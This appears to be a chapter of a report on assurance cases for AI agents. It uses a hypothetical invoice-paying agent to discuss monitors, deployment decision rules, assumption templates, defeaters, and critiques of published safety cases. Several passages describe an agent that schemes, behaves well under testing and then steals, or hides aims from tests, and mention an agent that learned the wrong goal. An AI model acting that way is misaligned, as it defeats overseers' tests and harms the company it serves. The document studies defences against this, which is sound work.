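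Recognising unfamiliar situations has proved difficult. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, having learned the wrong goal. Plaut and collaborators let a similar agent hand control to an expert. Several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so an agent that was stuck for a long time usually ended up asking. This method works only because running to the wall does no harm.

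In a simpler and more successful experiment, researchers gave 12 language models 144 tasks with simulated tools and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The instruction may have worked just by mentioning safety, a possibility the researchers had not yet tested separately.

Plaut also has mathematical results on irreversible mistakes. An agent that learns only by trying things can't avoid them, because it finds out which action was fatal by taking it. In one theorem, the agent can ask a mentor for help. It eventually performs almost as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, but it has to measure perfectly how similar each new situation is to earlier ones. Another theorem needs no mentor, but assumes that the agent has a safe fallback and that results don't suddenly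 get much worse as situations become less familiar. Fraud can easily violate the second assumption, since one added line can turn a harmless invoice into a theft.

Plaut lists several failures that the agenda doesn't cover:

- Problems that already existed in training, because they were too rare to notice or because the developer accepted them.
- Harm that arises when several agents interact, even though each is safe on its own.
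- Privacy problems.

Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but replies that the method is meant for training agents, not for catching bad ones after release. An agent that is unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask, like the robot in the off-switch game. For the company, this kind of caution suits the handwritten invoices from Osaka, but it can't be the safeguard against an agent that schemes.

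A fallback also requires a safe state. An unpaid invoice can usually wait until Monday, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane, so it needs a separate backup system.

### Adding a second argument

More evidence of the same kind can't make up for a false assumption. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, give the example of a protection system that passes 4,603 tests. If the tests represent real use, an assessor can be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is only 99% sure of that assumption, the doubt about the failure rate can double from 1% to about 2%. Further tests reduce the original 1%, but not the doubt about the assumption. The safety case for the shutdown software at Sizewell B therefore used two lines of argument.

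Littlewood and Wright worked out how much a second argument adds to confidence in a safety claim in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). Their first argument is a run of tests without failures, which depends on a correct oracle, the method for deciding whether each result was right. The second is a proof that the software meets its specification, which depends on the specification being correct. If the same people produced the oracle and the specification and misunderstood what the system should do, both may be wrong.

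The table shows the probability that the system still fails more than once in 1,000 demands after everything has gone well. The oracle and the specification each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The 10% row is from the paper, and the other two use different values in its formula.

| Chance that both are wrong | Proof only | Tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 12% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
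| 10% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

If errors in the specification and the test oracle are independent, adding the proof to the tests halves the doubt. If the errors often coincide, the proof barely helps, and if they always coincide, it increases the doubt. This is because the model pessimistically assumes that any system passes a proof against a wrong specification, while many systems fail against a correct one. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the specification is wrong, and if the oracle is wrong too, the tests provide little evidence that the system is correct.

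In the paper's example, tests alone give 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7%. Littlewood and Wright don't say that real experts would hold beliefs that produce this drop, and some of the inputs look unrealistic. Shared errors are the more practical worry. In a favourable example, where the errors coincide less often than chance would predict, two arguments that each leave 12% doubt leave 4.5% together, compared with 1.4% if the two doubts were multiplied.

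AI developers face the same problem when they combine safety techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one share almost all their weaknesses. A better combination is debate with representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The clearest weakness those two share is that a model may generalise dangerously from its training, so even this pair doesn't protect against distribution shift. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about the techniques, not on experiments.

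The company can use its table of scenarios to find a second argument that holds where the first fails. An argument based on another 30,000 tests would fail in the same scenarios. The proof that payments go only to approved accounts would cover the scheming agent, though not a fraudster who has tricked a clerk.

### Events that force a reassessment

The company should decide before launch which events will make it reassess the agent, because managers will find it harder to stop a system that people already depend on. These events should include a new model, new permissions, changed payment software and any new use, which by Khlaaf's reasoning needs its own assessment anyway. They should also include close calls. If a clerk happens to notice a fraudulent payment a minute before it goes out, the safeguards have failed even though the company lost nothing.

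Approvals should expire when circumstances change. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short scenarios to test this. A version of the rules that kept old approvals after the context or policy changed got five wrong.

Such a list can miss slow change. If handwritten invoices grow from 1% of the work to 20% over two years, no single month brings a new kind of task, so the company needs a threshold, such as 3%, that triggers a review. The people who run the project may be tempted to raise the threshold when they reach it, so someone else should have to approve any change. If the first loss is irreversible, a review afterwards can't undo it.

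### Not deploying

Declining to use the system removes its risk, but someone still has to do the work. If clerks pay the invoices instead, they also make mistakes and fall for frauds. Suppose their yearly chance of a serious loss is 0.5%. The agent's total chance is 1.1% without a monitor, 0.8% with the monitor that catches 30% of harmful departures, and 0.2% with the one that catches 90%. The agent is safer than the clerks only if its monitor catches more than 60%, so the company should find out what share the monitor catches before it decides.

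For the most capable AI systems, one developer's refusal may not prevent the harm, because others can go ahead. Dung and Mai point out that building only AI at the level of 2010 would be safe but is not a serious proposal, since too many people have reasons to build more. This is an argument for common rules, but it doesn't make any particular system safe to release.

A middle course is to let the agent read invoices and prepare payments but have a person release them. This works as long as that person has time to look at each one.

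### A decision rule

The company can first remove any permissions the agent doesn't need, then consider each excluded scenario. If a scenario adds so little risk that the company would accept it without a safeguard, the company should record the scenario and the event that would make it reconsider. The worse the harm, the smaller that risk has to be. For every other scenario, the response depends on whether the company could repair the harm and whether it would detect the departure in time.

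| | Detectable before the harm | Not detectable in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm can be repaired** | Monitor, and correct errors as they appear | Cap the size of each loss, and check afterwards |
| **Harm can't be repaired** | Stop automatically until a person has checked | Remove the ability to cause the harm, or find a second argument that holds in this case; otherwise don't deploy |

The company should treat a departure as undetectable if nobody has tested whether a monitor would notice it. An agent that behaves well until it can empty an account is undetectable and very hard to recover from, and at 0.004 it is the largest risk in the company's breakdown. The company should therefore let the agent pay only approved accounts. If the business can't work that way, the clerks should keep paying the invoices.

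## Writing a guarantee's assumptions honestly

After deciding what to do about each excluded case, the company still has to tell buyers what its figure means. Its current statement is one sentence long and omits half of the assumptions behind the figure. A better statement would list each assumption separately and put the main exclusions next to the headline figure, where buyers will see them.

### A template

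For each assumption, the writer gives:

1. A statement that someone could show to be false.
2. The evidence for it.
3. The writer's confidence that it holds, as a number or a range.
4. What happens to the guarantee if it is false.
5. How anyone would notice.
6. Who is responsible for checking it, and for acting if it fails.
7. When the entry expires, either on a date or after a stated event.

Most of the effort goes into writing the first entry. A clerk can check "Every task is of one of the 14 kinds on our list" against a day's work and might find it false, whereas "The agent handles ordinary tasks" is so vague that it can hardly be false.

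The writer names the main exclusions beside the headline claim, along with an estimate of how much of the total risk they contain. For the company's agent, the exclusions contain about 91% of the risk, since the guarantee covers only 8.7%.

### Guidelines from engineering

Li and colleagues ended their survey of engineering papers with four guidelines, one for each gap they found. All four also apply to the invoice agent.

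| Subject | What the author should report | Possible entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Whether the guarantee depends on how the system starts, and how the result changes as the permitted starting states vary | The agent begins each task without notes from earlier ones |
| Sensing | Limits on noise, delay and lost measurements, and minimum detection rates | How blurred a scan can be before the agent misreads it |
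| Neural networks | Measured properties of the network, such as how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy | How often the agent is right when it reports 99% confidence |
| Uncertainty | What is random, and how much risk is acceptable from each source | The chance of an unlucky set of tests, and the chance of harm in a task |

For the last guideline, they recommend a standard form:

Pr_D[Pr_Ω[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

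D is the data collection and Ω is what happens in operation. In the company's original statement, α is 1 in 10,000 and δ is 5%. If the company repeated its whole test programme many times, calculating a new limit each time, the limit would be true in at least 95% of the repeats. A buyer who sees only "95% confidence" may think that one payment in twenty goes wrong, so the statement should give both numbers and explain what each refers to.

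Li and colleagues expect these habits to make guarantees easier to compare and to apply to real systems, but they have not tested this.

### Recording reasons for doubt

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using a notation such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence or Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smallest ones. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Where a step has a gap, the engineers fill it with an assumption, called a side claim, which needs evidence like any other claim.

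In their example, three claims support the conclusion that a test process is sound: the method for judging results is right, the test procedure is right, and the tested software is the software in use. The inference also needs a side claim that nothing else could make the tests misleading. While the argument is still a draft, a tool can insert a side claim that something is missing, to remind the author.

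They also set a demanding standard for evidence, which has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they describe is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here c is the claim and e is the evidence. Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence close to 0, and evidence against the claim below 0. For example, c could be the assumption that the agent behaves in use as it does in tests. The 30,000 clean tests score about zero, because a scheming agent would have passed them too. Suppose the company then stages a convincing chance to steal, which an honest agent would turn down 99% of the time and a scheming one 60% of the time. If the agent turns it down, the score is about 0.25, which is weak evidence for the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise against putting in numbers, but they think even an informal comparison like this helps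 significantly.

A recorded reason why a safety argument might fail is called a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which for the invoice agent might look like this:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a supplier who fooled the agent last week.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as graders who had ten seconds for each task.
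- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion doesn't follow, such as tests in English for an agent that will also read Japanese.

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so they tend to read the evidence in its favor. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) starts from this confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues treat a safety case as incomplete until its builders have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

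Developers who accept a doubt about a guarantee should say so and explain why. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, but predicted that the argument would still hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that DeepMind neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. It also recommends that the safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

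The RobotCorp example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is closer to what a reader needs, because it has a table giving the target, status and severity of each defeater. The table lists the worry that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond as "Acknowledged, unresolved", with high severity. Such an entry doesn't mean the case will fail, and a table with no open entries would be more suspicious.

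The closest model for the template is the form proposed in *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws 16 criteria for good documentation from 46 papers and turns them into fields such as rationale, severity, trigger, monitoring, residual risk and status. One card concerns a drone whose safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. If the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies their shared errors. The card includes a remedy, notes that it isn't available on all aircraft, and leaves the defeater open.

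Gohar and colleagues noticed that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and their form for recording defeaters makes it harder to write one that vague. So far they have demonstrated the form on two case studies and have not tested how other people use it. They also warn that people can fill in forms for minor doubts and leave out the serious ones.

### Essential and fragile assumptions

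The writer can keep the important assumptions from getting lost in a long list by using assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change a lot if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning plausible events could make them fail within the planning period. For each one, they choose early signs of trouble to watch for (signposts), actions that help keep the assumption true (shaping actions), and actions that prepare for its failure (hedging actions).

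The company's assumption that the payment software stays the same is both load-bearing and vulnerable. The vendor's notice of an update would be a signpost. A contract that lets the company postpone updates until it has run new tests would be a shaping action, and keeping enough clerks who can pay invoices by hand would be a hedging action. The assumption that the server's clock is right matters much less and rarely fails, so it can go at the bottom of the list. The assumption about the agent's conduct in use should go near the top because it is load-bearing and nobody knows how vulnerable it is or what a reliable signpost would be.

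Somebody also has to accept the risk that remains. In safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, developers document everything they have done about a risk they can't remove, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the rest or spend more on reducing it. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A hazard log lists the hazards and the work still to be done on them.

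For the invoice agent, the owner of an assumption should be someone with the authority to switch the agent off, such as the treasurer. A junior analyst who can't stop a payment could only report problems.

### The Mythos Preview correction

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a few words can broaden a claim. Anthropic published the first version on 7 April and a corrected one on 10 April.

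| Subject | 7 April | 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping risks low | "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so" | For at least the failures identified in this model, "there is an achievable path to significant improvement" |
| Obstacles | No fundamental barriers | No fundamental barriers "at current and near-future capability levels" |
| What will need heavy investment | Keeping "alignment risks low" | Keeping risks low "even for just alignment failure modes similar to those" already identified |
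| Simulated attacks on the monitoring of training | Seemed to cover the whole monitoring system | Covered one key component |

In the first version, "doing so" meant keeping risks low, without limiting the claim to particular models or failures. A critic objected that if AI advanced as fast as Anthropic expected, neither Anthropic nor anyone else had a path with even a 10% chance of keeping the existential risk that Anthropic imposes below 2%. Anthropic replied that the sentence had referred only to the failures already identified in Mythos Preview.

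The new wording weakens the claim in two ways. It describes a path to "significant improvement" instead of low risk. Cutting a 10% risk to 5% would be a significant improvement, but few people would call a 5% risk low. The claim about barriers also no longer covers capabilities beyond the near future. The changelog mentions neither change and describes the new wording as a clarification of which risks the paragraphs discuss.

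Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the text within three days and putting a dated changelog at the front. The template would probably have exposed the problem sooner, because the writer would have had to decide what counts as "low", for which models and until when. The critic's version is easier to test than either of Anthropic's because it gives specific figures, 10% and 2%.

The same document shows how easily exclusions get separated from the headline. The overall rating is in the introduction, but the document doesn't say until the threat model that the assessment leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Near the end, Anthropic estimates that the six routes to harm it studied, together with similar ones, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk", but it gives no number. The estimate is also hard to support, since Anthropic says in the same paragraph that it doesn't think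 anyone understands these risks deeply.

The assessment had no expiry date either. Anthropic said it would probably repeat the analysis for training runs that could change the result. By August it had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", Axios reported.

### The company's statement, before and after

The company's original statement was:

> Our agent causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, for ordinary tasks, honest users and the current model.

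Suppose filling in the template leads the company to check two things it had taken for granted. Its testers wrote ten versions of each task, and the results across versions are slightly correlated, so the 30,000 tests count as only about 15,800 independent ones. The company also hides 200 harmful payments among the test records, and the graders find 180, which supports a detection rate of at least 85%. The limit becomes 3 ÷ (15,800 × 0.85), or about 2.2 in 10,000, which the company rounds up to 1 in 4,000.

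The company also has to define harm. DeepMind's safety case never defined "severe harm", so its reviewers had to supply a definition before they could assess it. The new statement reads:

> In 30,000 test tasks, our graders found no harmful payment, meaning one that is for the wrong amount, goes to the wrong party or pays a bill twice. We are 95% confident that the agent makes a harmful payment in fewer than 1 in 4,000 tasks, assuming that no supplier or employee tries to deceive it, the payment software does not change, and the agent behaves in use as it did in tests. We estimate that about 90% of the yearly risk of losing more than $1 million comes from cases where at least one of these assumptions is false, though the true share could be anywhere from two-thirds to 98%. Our treasurer is responsible for this statement, which expires on 30 June, or earlier if we learn that an assumption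 is false.

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | If it is false | How we would notice | Responsible | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves in use as it does in tests | None that would rule out scheming | 99.5%, a guess | No limit on harm in any task | Perhaps only after a loss | Treasurer | 30 June |
| The payment software, permissions and instructions are those we tested | Daily comparison of settings | 98.5% | The limit describes an earlier set-up | The comparison raises an alarm | Software team | At any change |
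| No supplier tries to deceive the agent | No known attempt so far | 98% | No limit for those invoices | Calls to a sample of suppliers | Fraud team | At the first attempt |
| No employee gives the agent a false instruction | Yearly audits | 99% | No limit for those tasks | The next audit | Auditor | 30 June |
| Every task is of one of the 14 kinds on our list | Software rejects all others | 99.9% | No limit for the new kind | Monthly check of 100 tasks | Head of accounts | When the list changes |
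| The model is the version we tested | Each payment record includes the version | 99.9% | The limit describes another model | The records show a different version | Software team | At any new version |
| The tests are worth 15,800 independent draws from our real work | Comparison with last year's tasks | 90% | The limit rises | Quarterly count of each kind of task | Test team | Next quarter |
| Graders notice at least 85% of harmful payments | They found 180 of 200 hidden ones | 95% | At 50%, the limit is about 1 in 2,600 | New hidden payments every six months | Test team | 30 June |

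The first six confidences concern the coming period. Their product is about 95%, which matches the company's estimate of how often the scope holds. The last two concern tests that have already happened, so they affect the limit itself.

The new limit is two and a half times the old one, although the agent hasn't changed. The first row will be the most awkward to publish, because the company has to admit that it is guessing about its largest risk. If the company later restricts the agent to approved accounts, it can replace "no limit on harm" with less alarming wording, and it should recalculate the share of risk.

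A salesman will still want one line for the website. It could read, "Fewer than 1 in 4,000 routine payments go wrong if nobody is cheating, but most of the risk is in the cases this figure excludes." That is less catchy than the number alone, but it is hard to quote without the exclusions.

### Common faults

| Fault | Example | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| An exclusion in a footnote | "Safe payments*", with "*honest suppliers only" at the bottom of the page | The same condition, in the sentence that contains the figure |
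| A condition nobody can test | "Under normal use" | "For typed invoices in English of up to $10,000" |
| "Evidence of no" where the writer has only "no evidence of" | "The agent has no hidden aims" | "Our tests detect 60% of the hidden aims we plant, and found none in this agent" |
| A disclaimer that covers everything | "No system is perfect, and unexpected behaviour may occur" | The few exclusions that contain most of the risk |

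A disclaimer for "unexpected behaviour" makes the guarantee vacuous, since nobody expects the agent to fail.

The fault about evidence is easy to commit in good faith. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, quotes Anthropic as concluding in April that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic had seen no signs of such propensities, and it argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. The conclusion can't be stronger than that argument. Elsewhere Anthropic wrote, more carefully, that it could not confidently rule out rare misaligned actions in response to unusual prompts.

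A clean result means more when the test is better at finding the problem. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of hidden aims before testing, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would find such aims 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.1%. If it would find them only 10% of the time, the chance is still 0.9%. Testers could truthfully write "we found no sign of hidden aims" in either case, so they should also state how often their test would find hidden aims that exist.

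### Does candour help attackers or punish honest developers?

The company can publish the kinds of case it excludes but share details that would help a fraudster only with buyers who agree to keep them confidential. One such detail is the amount above which staff check payments by hand. Publishing "We have not tested invoices designed to deceive the agent" would help fraudsters little, because they would try such invoices anyway.

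*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that AI developers do something similar by disclosing that more evidence exists, explaining its role in the argument, and letting trusted reviewers see it where possible. Anthropic withheld parts of its April report that could have aided misuse or revealed trade secrets, and said it would ask the reviewers who saw the full text whether the redactions were appropriate. The estimate of how much risk lies outside the guarantee should still include the withheld cases, because otherwise developers could lower the estimate by keeping cases secret. Small buyers will usually have to trust reviewers they didn't choose.

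It is harder to answer the commercial objection that a rival with the same agent and the same tests can keep advertising 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's reviewers worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases, and DeepMind had exposed itself to that criticism by setting out its argument unusually clearly. Critics could likewise criticize one of Anthropic's sentences in detail because Anthropic had published a long report, whereas a developer that publishes nothing avoids this kind of criticism.

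Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by assuming the worst about anything a seller leaves out. If the rival doesn't disclose how many of its 30,000 tests were versions of the same task, a buyer might assume ten versions of each, always with the same result, which gives a limit of 1 in 1,000. The honest company's 1 in 4,000 then looks better, and the rival can improve its position only by publishing the facts. Buyers need some statistical skill and bargaining power to do this, so a regulator or trade association could do more by requiring every seller to use the same template.

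Employees also need a reason to be candid. DeepMind's reviewers recommend a no-blame culture, with the organisation as the author of the safety case. The company can still make a named person responsible for checking each assumption and reporting on it, as long as it doesn't blame that person for writing "a guess" in the confidence column.
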